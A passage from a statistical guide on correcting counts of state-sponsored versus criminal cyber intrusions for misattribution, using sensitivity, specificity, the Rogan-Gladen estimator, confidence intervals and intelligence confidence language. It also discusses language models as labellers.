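The corrected sensitivity is 54 out of 68, or 79%, and the corrected specificity is 126 out of 132, or 95%. Both are close to the rates from the outside set, as expected, since the invented numbers are for the same analysts.

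Correcting the count with the naive rates would make the estimate much worse. Under those rates, about 40 true state intrusions among the 200 would produce the 60 observed state labels, because the analysts would recognise 37 of them and mislabel 23 criminal intrusions as state. That estimate of 40 is far below the 68 in the corrected table and below even the raw count of 60.

The correction assumes that, among intrusions with the same label, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether a state was actually responsible. The checker may still examine intrusions labeled as state work more often than those labeled as criminal.

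That could easily be false for the criminal labels. If the checker picked the 20 because something about them looked odd, such as a ransomware attack without encryption, state intrusions may be rarer among the other 120. If 5% of the 120 were state intrusions instead of 10%, the sensitivity would be 87%. But if the best-disguised state intrusions never aroused suspicion, they may be more common among the 120, and if the share were 20%, the sensitivity would be 68%. The specificity would stay between 95% and 96%, because a few more or fewer hidden state intrusions hardly change the large number of criminal ones.

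The best remedy is to choose cases at random within each label before anyone looks for oddities. If the cases have already been chosen another way, the checker can record what influenced the choice and make the correction separately for each kind of case. Suppose that 100 of the 140 criminal labels involved encryption and 40 involved only theft. The checker examined 5 encryption cases and found no state intrusions, then examined 15 theft cases and found 2. The expected number of state intrusions mislabeled as criminal is then 0 among the 100 and about 5 among the 40, instead of the 14 estimated by treating all 140 alike, and the estimated sensitivity rises to 91%. But finding none in 5 encryption cases is weak evidence that there are none in all 100.

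The simple version also suffers from small numbers, since its estimate of 14 missed state intrusions is based on 2 cases. The sensitivity would have been 89% if the checker had found 1 and 72% if the checker had found 3. As its title indicates, the simulation study that described the prostate test found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, which here means few missed state intrusions among the checked cases. Additional checks should therefore go mostly to the criminal labels, even though the state labels attract the attention.

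### Tests where the culprit is known

A contest or a simulation avoids these problems because the organisers know who carried out every attack. The 2015 study by Nunes and colleagues used traffic recorded at a 2013 DEFCON contest, in which 20 teams defended their own machines and attacked everyone else's. The recordings contained around 10 million attacks. For each target team, the researchers trained classifiers on the first 90% of the attacks and tested how well they identified the attacker in the remaining 10%.

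Guessing at random among the 19 possible attackers would be right about 5% of the time. The best classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), was right 37% of the time on average. An attack counted as deceptive if several teams used the same payload, or attack code, against the same target. Just under 35% of distinct attacks were deceptive. But teams reused successful code so often that copies sent by later users made up almost 90% of all attacks, and these copies caused most of the errors.

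Removing some copies from the training data raised average accuracy to 42% at best. Keeping only the copies sent by the first team to use each payload lowered the average to 34%, so the removed copies contained useful information about the teams that sent them. Results also varied widely between targets. The method with the best average lowered accuracy for one target from 48% to 16%.

The deception was limited to reusing code, whereas the TV5Monde attackers invented a whole persona. The test also required only a team's name, so it doesn't measure confusion between states and criminals.

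A newer test has the same limitation. Weinberg (2026), in *ARCANE*, simulated 96 campaigns by eight state groups from North Korea, Russia, China and Iran. His program received signals like those a hidden tracker in a stolen document sends back when the thief opens it, and combined evidence from earlier campaigns to infer which group was behind a new one. It was right 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile of each group scored 43.2%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

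All eight groups in the test worked for states. Because the test included no criminals, nobody can calculate a specificity from it, and a sensitivity of 100% would be meaningless.

Weinberg thinks accuracy was low because the groups behaved too much alike. Making the simulated attackers more evasive hardly affected accuracy, whereas deception was the main source of error in the DEFCON data. The two results are compatible because Weinberg's attackers hid their location and changed tools but did not try to impersonate a particular rival. He also based the simulated groups on published profiles of real ones, so if analysts had assigned some past attacks to the wrong groups, the simulation would contain the same errors.

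A test of any program, including a language model, can supply the error rates needed here only if it contains both state and criminal intrusions and scores whether the program correctly labels each one as state or criminal. A language model's training data may include the report that named the culprit, so a correct answer may come from memory. Tests of language models should therefore use intrusions whose culprits became public only after the model's training data ends.

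### Official certainty

Some officials would say that these doubts do not apply to their own attributions. At a Vanderbilt University panel on attribution in May 2022, Rob Joyce, then the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, acknowledged that complete confidence is hard to achieve. But he said that when the White House publicly names a culprit, as it did for the Sony Pictures and NotPetya attacks, "that's 100 percent", according to SC Magazine's summary of a report by The Register.

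This deserves to be taken seriously because officials can draw on intelligence that security firms lack. Davis and colleagues note that intercepted communications can reveal what the attackers intended as well as what they did. Falsely accusing another government would also be embarrassing, so the White House may well make its rare accusations only when it is sure.

Confidence in an attribution still doesn't measure how often such attributions are right. Governments often withhold the evidence for official attributions to protect their sources, so outsiders can't check how accurate they are. Davis and colleagues found that public attributions often met with suspicion and requests for more transparency. Using official attributions as the truth in a verified set wouldn't test them either, because they would all count as correct.

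Joyce's claim, even if correct, covers only the attributions that the White House makes. Suppose the White House named a state in 12 of the 67 true state intrusions in the invented list and never accused one wrongly. Its specificity and the predictive value of its state label would both be 100%, but it would have identified only 18% of the state intrusions. Real governments do leave many intrusions unattributed. Davis and colleagues note that, as of 2017, the United States had never officially attributed the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, although many people blamed China.

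Official attributions are therefore most useful for confirming state labels. If the White House says nothing about an intrusion, it should remain without an official label, because officials may not know who was responsible, may not want to reveal how they know, or may see no political benefit in speaking.

### Can a graded judgement have an error rate?

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process that reduces uncertainty by degrees, not a problem that is either solved or unsolved. At the technical level, they call it "an art as much as a science". No checklist works for every case, and experienced investigators rely partly on intuition. On this view, it seems too crude to sort intrusions into "state" and "criminal" and give analysts a fixed error rate.

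The four-cell table loses information because it counts tentative and confident state labels the same, so analysts' statements of confidence need separate treatment. But a judgement can depend on skill and still have an error rate. Radiologists also use experience to read scans, and a hospital can still compare their readings with biopsies. The error rate is an average over many judgements, and the analysts need not have reached them all in the same way.

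Davis and colleagues partly answer the comparison with art. They found no standard method for assessing evidence and no common scale of confidence across the cases they studied, so some of the variation may come from the lack of shared procedures. They propose an independent organisation to investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. They also say that a record of accuracy helps make an investigator credible, but establishing one requires checking past attributions against the truth.

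One error rate may not fit every case, because Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from how an intrusion worked to who was responsible and why. The distinction between state and criminal belongs to that later stage. Investigators who are excellent at reconstructing how malware got into a network could still be mediocre at telling whom its operator worked for. If there are enough verified cases, it also makes sense to calculate separate rates for damaging intrusions and minor ones, because the damaging ones are investigated more thoroughly.

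### When attackers change the error rates

Attackers can read reports about attribution and change their methods in response. Davis and colleagues warn that if investigators came to treat one technical clue as decisive, sophisticated attackers would try to fake it. An error rate measured before they did so would then be too low.

Experts disagree about how willing states are to plant false clues. According to Dissent (2022) in *False-flag cyberattacks a red line for nation-states, says Mandiant boss*, Kevin Mandia, the head of the security firm Mandiant, spoke on the same panel as Joyce and called avoiding false flags "one of the last rules of the playground" that a modern nation might not want to break. In SC Magazine's summary, false flags are attacks that pin the blame on another country. States could follow that rule and still pose as criminals or jihadists, the kind of disguise that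 distorts a count of state intrusions.

MuddyWater may have adapted in this way. Researchers linked the group to an attack involving Qilin, another ransomware operation, in late 2025 and publicly blamed Iran's intelligence ministry for it. Rapid7 considers it plausible that MuddyWater then switched to the Chaos name to avoid being recognised again. Changes like this would lower the sensitivity. Criminals who learn from reports on state attacks, as the Odinaff thieves apparently did, would lower the specificity.

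A change in analysts' sensitivity can look like a change in the threat. Suppose states became better at hiding, so that the invented analysts' sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60 while the true number of state intrusions stayed at 67. The number of state labels would fall from 60 to about 47, and anyone reading the raw count would see an apparent drop of more than a fifth in state activity.

Recent verified cases are the best protection against this, but they are the hardest to get. The Berkeley intrusions began in 1986 but the case came to trial in 1990, and France took ten years to officially blame the GRU for the TV5Monde attack. The record of every verified case should include the date of the intrusion. Someone correcting this year's labels with rates from older cases should also try lower values for both sensitivity and specificity.

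## Correcting the state share and putting an interval on it

In the verified cases from outside the list, the invented analysts had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 estimates the true share from these two rates and the labelled share of 30%. They wanted to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test, which is the same problem. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive the formula in a few lines in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

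State labels come from the true state intrusions that analysts recognise and from the criminal ones that they mislabel, so

labelled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

labelled share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share.

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

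corrected share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the invented list, the corrected state share is (0.30 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333, or about 67 of the 200 attributed intrusions.

The same calculation can be done in counts of intrusions. If all 200 were criminal, the analysts would still be expected to label 10 of them state, which leaves 50 of the 60 state labels to explain. Replacing one criminal intrusion with a state one raises the expected number of state labels by 0.75, because analysts give that label to 80% of state intrusions and 5% of criminal ones. Explaining the other 50 labels takes about 67 replacements, so the corrected estimate is about 67 state intrusions.

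Even in medicine, where the formula is well known, most researchers don't use it. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (2025) reviewed 314 publications that estimated how many people had antibodies to the COVID-19 virus, and 76% made no correction. Of the 122 uncorrected publications that reported both error rates, 60% were still within one percentage point of the expected true value, though the worst was about 12 points too low. But the antibody tests had a median specificity of 99.6%, and nobody has shown that attribution works nearly that well.

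### Why specificity matters more when state intrusions are rare

The table keeps the 60 state labels and changes one error rate at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | State intrusions among the 200 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 67 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 75 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 46 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 53 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 91 |

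At a specificity of 0.70, analysts would label 30% of a collection of only criminal intrusions as state work. All 60 state labels could then be mistakes, and the formula gives an estimated state share of zero.

Lower specificity reduces the corrected share, and lower sensitivity raises it. A small change in specificity moves the corrected share by (1 − true share) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times that change. For sensitivity, the numerator is the true share. In the invented example, a change of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected share by about 0.9 points, and the same change in sensitivity moves it by about 0.4. Specificity has about twice the effect because it applies to the 133 criminal intrusions, while sensitivity applies to the 67 state ones.

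The gap between the effects of specificity and sensitivity widens quickly as state intrusions become rarer. If the analysts had labelled only 18 of the 200 intrusions as state work, the corrected share would be 5.3%, or about 11 intrusions. Lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 would cut the estimate to 2.7%, and raising it to 0.97 would give 7.8%. Varying the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 would keep the estimate between 4.7% and 6.2%. Anyone studying firms that states seldom attack therefore needs a very precise estimate of how often analysts mistake criminals for states, but only a rough estimate of how many state intrusions they miss.

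A medical example in Edwards and colleagues' paper shows how little evidence such an estimate may rest on. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The specificity came from a separate study in which 31 of 32 uninfected people tested negative, and the corrected figure was 2.4%. If all 32 had tested negative, it would have been nearly 6%.

### Impossible and unstable answers

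Some combinations of labelled share and error rates give an impossible corrected share. If the labelled share is lower than 1 − specificity, the analysts have used fewer state labels than their mistakes alone should have produced, and the corrected share is negative. With a specificity of 0.65, for example, the corrected state share for the invented list would be −11%. If the labelled share is higher than the sensitivity, the corrected share exceeds 100%.

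Both happen with real data. The COVID-19 review describes a study of Swiss schoolchildren in which 94.5% tested positive in June 2022, using a test that detected 94% of true cases and had a specificity of 99.2%. The formula would put the true share at 100.5%, an excess small enough to be chance. The problem is worse in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the specificity estimate relied on three verified items, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. The paper kept its raw rates as the main result.

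The usual remedy is to replace a negative share with 0 and a share above 1 with 1, but this hides a sign that the error rates may be wrong. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) suggest that it may be better not to correct the share until someone has checked whether the error rates are reliable and relevant. An analyst who replaces the share should therefore report the original value too.

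The rule also works in reverse. Since the invented labelled share is 30%, an analyst who believes that labelling does better than chance can rule out any specificity below 0.70 and any sensitivity below 0.30. This constraint is weak, but the analyst doesn't have to verify any cases to get it.

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index and measures how well the labels separate the classes. It is 0.75 for the invented analysts. If it is zero, analysts apply the label "state" to criminal and state intrusions at the same rate, so the labels contain no information about the true share and the formula is undefined.

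An index close to zero is more dangerous, because the formula still gives an answer that may look reasonable. With a sensitivity of 0.35 and a specificity of 0.75, the index is 0.10 and the invented list has a corrected share of 50%. Two more state labels among the 200 would raise that to 60%. An estimate that changes by ten percentage points because of two labels isn't worth using.

### Error rates from the wrong population

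As in the previous section, an outside verified set can have a different mix of state and criminal cases from the list, as long as the error rates are the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. When they varied the share of correct answers in the verified set, the estimator remained unbiased, while the other corrections they tested became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this even though it promotes a rival method. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed below 0.007, while the rival was too high or too low by 0.14 when the mixes differed most.

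In the invented example, the bias could be large. Suppose the outside set had contained 100 state cases and 40 criminal ones, instead of 40 and 100, and analysts had made errors at the same rates. Then 98% of its state labels would be right, and 34% of its criminal labels would be on state intrusions. Applying these predictive values to the 60 state labels and 140 criminal labels on the invented list would give an estimate of 107 state intrusions, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 67.

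Correcting a comparison between two groups with a single set of error rates can make it worse if the groups' error rates differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports simulations of this for groups that truly differed by five percentage points. As the gap between their error rates grew, the corrected comparison eventually became more biased than the raw one. In a case with real data, biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the corrected comparison indicated with high confidence that the wrong language model was better.

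The same could happen in a comparison between two periods. In the earlier example, where states become better at hiding, the number of state labels falls from 60 to 47 while the true number of state intrusions stays at 67. An analyst who corrects the second period with the first period's error rates gets 49, so the correction increases the false drop from 22% to 27%.

If error rates are known to differ between kinds of victim or between periods, Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group separately and then combining the results in proportion to group size. Corrected counts are simply added. Suppose investigators examined 80 of the 200 invented intrusions thoroughly, with a sensitivity of 0.90, and the other 120 superficially, with a sensitivity of 0.60. Specificity is 0.95 in both groups, and each group has 30 of the state labels. The corrected counts are about 30.6 and 43.6, for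 a total of about 74.

A single sensitivity of 0.80 for both groups would have given 67. That sensitivity is the right average for a verified set in which two-thirds of the state cases were thoroughly investigated, and verified sets probably do contain mostly such cases. But most state intrusions on the list are in the superficial group, where analysts miss more of them. Splitting the cases leaves fewer verified ones for estimating each group's error rates. With only 40 verified state cases in total, the data may not support more than two groups.

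### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share depends on three samples, each of which could have come out differently. The list might have contained a few more or fewer state labels. The 40 verified state cases used to estimate sensitivity and the 100 verified criminal cases used to estimate specificity might have been easier or harder than usual. The standard formula combines these three sources of uncertainty by the delta method, which treats the estimator as linear near the observed values and adds up the effects of small errors in each input.

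Write *L* for the labelled share, *T* for the corrected share, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, and *J* for Youden's index. Let *n* be the length of the list, *m₁* the number of verified state cases and *m₀* the number of verified criminal cases. Then

variance of *T* = [ *L*(1 − *L*)/*n* + *T*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m₁* + (1 − *T*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m₀* ] / *J*².

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Result | Part of the total |
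|---|---|---:|---:|
| The list | 0.30 × 0.70 / 200 | 0.00105 | 62% |
| Sensitivity sample | 0.333² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 40 | 0.00044 | 26% |
| Specificity sample | 0.667² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 | 0.00021 | 12% |

The three results add up to 0.00171. Dividing by 0.75² gives a variance of 0.0030, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.055. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0.23 to 0.44. This is much wider than the uncorrected share's interval of 0.24 to 0.36. The corrected interval corresponds to about 45 to 88 state intrusions. Over 500 firm-years, that is a base rate of 0.09 to 0.18 state intrusions per firm per year, if we treat the total of 200 as fixed and leave out the unattributed cases.

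The formula also shows where more work would help. Doubling the number of verified state cases to 80 would reduce the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.051, because most of the uncertainty comes from the list. In the HIV example, about 80% of the variance comes from the 32 people used to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of verified cases between the classes. It holds when both error rates are close to 1. For the invented list, the rule gives roughly 65 state cases and 75 criminal ones. If only 9% of the labels were state, it would give about five criminal cases for every state case.

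The formula makes two assumptions that a list of intrusions can easily break. First, the verified cases must be separate from the list, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes in deriving the estimator's large-sample behaviour. Someone who has checked part of the list itself needs a different calculation. Second, the formula treats the 200 labels as independent, although victims of one campaign usually share an attribution. If 12 of the 60 state labels came from a single campaign and all the other intrusions were unrelated, a rough calculation that treats the campaign as one unit widens the interval to about 0.18 to 0.48.

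#### Whether the correction is worth its uncertainty

A corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that established this, and it is true of the invented example. The raw share is about 3 points too low and has a standard error of about 3 points, which together give a typical error of 4.7 points. The corrected share has almost no bias, but its typical error is 5.5 points.

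This is partly luck, because 33% is not far from the 20% at which these analysts' mistakes cancel. If states were behind half of the intrusions, the typical error would be 8.3 points for the raw share and 6.5 for the corrected one. An analyst can't know which situation applies without first estimating the error rates. The raw share's interval also ignores its bias, so it is too narrow even in the favourable case.

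#### A common shortcut

An interval for the corrected share should account for the uncertainty in both error rates and for the division by Youden's index, which magnifies every error in the labelled share. Calculating the interval as if someone had directly observed 67 state intrusions among 200 ignores both. It gives 0.27 to 0.40, which is hardly wider than the interval for the uncorrected share.

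An interval's coverage is how often it contains the truth when the whole study is repeated many times. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but by the variance formula above, the shortcut's interval has only about 76% in the invented example. If just 5% of the intrusions were state work, coverage would be about 57%. A longer list also lowers coverage, because the interval shrinks while the uncertainty about the error rates remains. With 2,000 intrusions and the same 140 verified cases, coverage would fall to about 43%.

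Lee and colleagues found the same kind of failure in simulations of a language-model grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They used 1,000 graded answers, 200 verified ones and 10,000 repetitions for each true share. The usual interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the grader's errors cancelled out. An interval that allowed for uncertainty from all three samples contained the true share close to 95% of the time at every value tested.

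### The Lang-Reiczigel interval

In 2014, Lang and Reiczigel devised the interval that did well in that test. It follows the delta method but first adjusts the data to avoid false certainty in small samples. If analysts got all 12 verified criminal cases right, the ordinary formula would treat specificity as known to be exactly 100%, which 12 cases can't establish.

For the invented list, the calculation goes as follows.

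1. Add 1.92 state labels and 1.92 criminal labels to the list. The labelled share becomes 61.92 / 203.84, or 0.304.
2. Add one correct and one incorrect label to each verified sample. The sensitivity becomes 33 / 42, or 0.786, and the specificity 96 / 102, or 0.941.
3. Put these rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula, which gives 0.337.
4. Put the adjusted rates and sample sizes into the variance formula, which gives a standard error of 0.057.
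5. Shift the centre of the interval slightly, to allow for the estimator's curvature. The shift is 2 × 1.96² × [ *T* *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m₁* − (1 − *T*) *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m₀* ], calculated with the adjusted values, and comes to 0.008. The centre moves to 0.345.
6. Go 1.96 standard errors to each side, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

The result is 0.23 to 0.46, slightly higher at the top than the plain delta method. The whole calculation fits in a spreadsheet.

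Very small verified samples produce very wide intervals, however long the list is. *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025) gives the example of a tuberculosis study in Ugandan cattle, in which 6% of 11,862 animals tested positive but the test's error rates were estimated from only 22 animals. The Lang-Reiczigel interval for the true share of infected cattle runs from 0 to 14.7%. The roughly 700 positive tests were not enough to show that any of the cattle had tuberculosis, because a specificity slightly below 100% could explain them all.

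### A Bayesian model

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity and updates all of them together. Flor and colleagues use beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1 and so suit shares and error rates. One can think of a beta distribution's two parameters as the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one.

The true share gets a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The sensitivity gets Beta(33, 9), from the 32 verified state cases that analysts labelled correctly and the 8 that they missed. The specificity gets Beta(96, 6), from 95 correct labels and 5 mistakes. For any combination of the three values, the equation at the start of this section gives the expected labelled share. The model then calculates the probability of 60 state labels out of 200 given that share, and gives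 more weight to combinations for which this probability is higher.

A computer draws many thousands of combinations according to these weights. The estimate is the average of the true shares drawn, and the interval is the shortest range that contains 95% of them. For the invented example, an approximate calculation gives an average of about 0.34 and a standard deviation of just under 0.06, so the interval is close to the Lang-Reiczigel interval.

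The model can also use expert opinion in place of a verified set, which nobody has published for attribution. An expert who thinks analysts recognise about 80% of state intrusions, and would give that estimate only as much weight as ten verified cases, could use Beta(8, 2) for the sensitivity. The resulting interval would be wide, and its reliability would depend on the expert's judgement.

The model never produces a negative share, because it gives no weight to impossible values. This can hide a contradiction between the labels and the error rates, since the model then estimates a small positive share and adjusts the error rates to fit. Running the plain formula as well takes a minute and would reveal the contradiction.

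### Which intervals hold up in simulation

Flor and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true share. They drew 1,000 sets of conditions at random, with true shares from 0 to 100% and sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 100%. The list had between 50 and 2,000 cases, and each error rate came from a verified sample of 50 to 5,000. They simulated 1,000 studies for each set. They discarded 21 of the million data sets because the simulated test appeared to do no better than chance.

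The point estimates hardly differed, though the Bayesian average was slightly more accurate overall, mostly because it did better on the 4% of data sets in which the Rogan-Gladen formula gave an impossible answer. The intervals differed a great deal in coverage. The Lang-Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both had coverage close to 95% and were about equally long. Four traditional intervals had coverage so low that the middle half of their results was entirely below 95%.

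Three of those four intervals treat the error rates as known exactly, so their failure is unsurprising. The fourth, Rogan and Gladen's, can allow for uncertain error rates, and Flor and colleagues attribute its failure to its normal approximation. But it was also much shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel interval, and the two should be similar in length if both include all three sources of uncertainty, so the version they tested may have left some out. The result is therefore weak evidence against the delta-method interval of 0.23 to 0.44, though with small samples there is no reason to prefer the delta-method interval to the adjusted one.

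An interval with good average coverage can still perform badly under some conditions. Hársfalvi reran the same 1,000 sets of conditions, with 20,000 simulated studies for each. The Bayesian interval's coverage was below 93% in 7.7% of the sets and fell to 88.4% in the worst one. The Lang-Reiczigel interval's coverage never fell below 92.6%. Reiczigel, who co-invented that interval, was Hársfalvi's supervisor, but the settings came from Flor and colleagues, and anyone can repeat the test. For a list like the invented one, the Lang-Reiczigel interval seems the better default. The Bayesian model is the better choice when expert opinion has to replace verified cases.

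Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the verified cases are unrepresentative of the list being corrected. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about its own correction, which applied error rates from 288 verified ratings to a different set of 300. A larger verified sample would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have shown that the rates applied to the second set. Likewise, the interval of 0.23 to 0.46 describes the uncertainty in the state share only if analysts make mistakes on this list as often as they did on the verified cases.

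### When a language model does the labelling

Several of these papers are about language models because researchers now use such models to sort large amounts of text. A model could label thousands of incident reports by whether they contain an attribution to a state, but its labels would need the same correction as an analyst's.

Recent studies calculate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data at random, with replacement, and redoing the whole calculation each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. The classifier had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the papers, drew new values for both error rates and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They resampled whole papers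 rather than single comments because comments on the same paper are related. Someone with a list of intrusions could resample whole campaigns, because intrusions in the same campaign are also related.

Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) also resample the data and the verified cases together in *AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models. The resulting intervals can be wide. They estimate that 52% of EuroLLM 9B's open answers to psychological questionnaires were authoritarian, with an interval from 33% to 100%. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, in a 2023 abstract listed by Stanford Health Care, warn that an ordinary bootstrap may fail when true cases are rare and the specificity is uncertain, conditions that could well apply to state intrusions at small firms.

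A model that reads incident reports may misread them, which adds to any mistakes the reports already contain about who was responsible. Suppose a model correctly records 95% of the state labels and 98% of the criminal labels in reports by the invented analysts. If its mistakes depend only on the label in the report, it will mark 76% of true state intrusions as state and 93% of true criminal intrusions as criminal. The formula should use these combined rates. Someone who checked the model only against human readers of the same reports would correct for the misreadings and recover the analysts' 30%, which still includes all of the analysts' own mistakes.

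The simplest way to measure both layers together is to have the model read the original reports on the verified cases and compare its answers with the established culprits. People judging the evidence should see neither the label nor the model's answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's judgements towards it. The measured error rates are then too low, which makes the correction too small.

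## Turning analysts' confidence language into probabilities

The corrections so far treat all 60 state labels in the invented example alike, although analysts may be nearly sure of some and half guessing at others. Suppose the analysts also reported high confidence in 30 of the labels, moderate confidence in 20 and low confidence in 10. It seems natural to give the high-confidence labels more weight, which requires turning words into numbers. However, analysts use two kinds of words to express different things.

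Analysts use likelihood terms, such as "likely" or "almost certain", to express how probable a judgement is. They use confidence levels (low, moderate or high) to grade the quality of the evidence behind the judgement, so a confidence level is not a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. A single tip from an unknown source may make it likely that a state was behind an intrusion, but analysts would have low confidence in that judgement.

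### Scales for likelihood

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the planner had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had agreed to the same phrase, yet when Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

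Kent and a colleague first tried to attach odds to 11 expressions, but decided that they couldn't justify such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades between impossibility and certainty. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision, and the scale never became compulsory.

The US now has an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026. Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

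| Term | Kent, 1964 | US directive | UK yardstick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost certain | 93% ± 6 | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% |
| Very or highly likely | same as "almost certain" | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely, probable | 75% ± 12 | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| About even | 50% ± 10 | 45–55% | no term |
| Realistic possibility | no term | no term | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 30% ± 10 | 20–45% | 25–35% |
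| Very or highly unlikely | no term | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Almost certainly not, remote | 7% ± 5 | 1–5% | up to 5% |

The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no word for it. The same word can also cover different ranges on the American and British scales. An American "unlikely" may mean 45%, which a British analyst would call a "realistic possibility". Anyone converting terms into numbers should therefore record which scale the writer used, if any. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments claims in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework.

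Some common expressions have no assigned probability. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when nobody could estimate the odds, and he objected to phrases like "distinctly possible". By that usage, a coder can't assign a probability to a report that an intrusion was "possibly" state work. Kent accepted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", which would make it about 75%. But ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) says that "we assess" and "we judge" only indicate that a judgement follows. Neither official scale gives a number for "suspected", the word UnitedHealth used for the state-linked attacker in its first filing about Change Healthcare.

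### What low, moderate and high confidence mean

British analysts choose a confidence rating with a tool that evaluates the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or volatile the subject is. The UK government describes the rating as a guide to how much weight readers should put on an assessment and, especially for judgements about the future, how easily it might change. A statement beside the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from. The ratings have no numerical ranges.

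The American directive doesn't define the three levels. It only lists what analysts may base confidence on, such as the quantity and quality of their sources, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. According to a US National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 and based on information up to April 2019, most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or how much room there was for deception. Officials separated likelihood from confidence because senior readers found the combination confusing.

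The paper also notes that analysts seem to choose "moderate" for most products. If so, the rating may cover everything from weak cases to strong ones written up cautiously, and a single probability would fit few of them well.

Likelihood and confidence are separate but related. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. But the paper calls it nonsensical to claim that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then express low confidence in the claim. Poor evidence can't support near-certainty, so low confidence, unlike high confidence, limits how far a probability can be from an even chance or from whatever the analyst would have assumed without the evidence.

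Security firms borrow the vocabulary. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts ODNI's published scale for the company's own research team:

| Level | What it generally means at Sophos |
|---|---|
| High | Consistent, high-quality reports from several sources, few gaps or assumptions, little potential for deception |
| Moderate | Credible and plausible information with too little corroboration, and perhaps some evidence pointing the other way |
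| Low | Fragmented, dated or poorly corroborated information, doubtful sources, or many assumptions |

Sophos adds that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. This could happen, for example, because analysts judge the potential for deception from what they can see. They may lower their confidence if a state leaves clumsy false clues, but not if it convincingly disguises itself as a criminal group, so they could assign their highest confidence grade to some of their worst mistakes.

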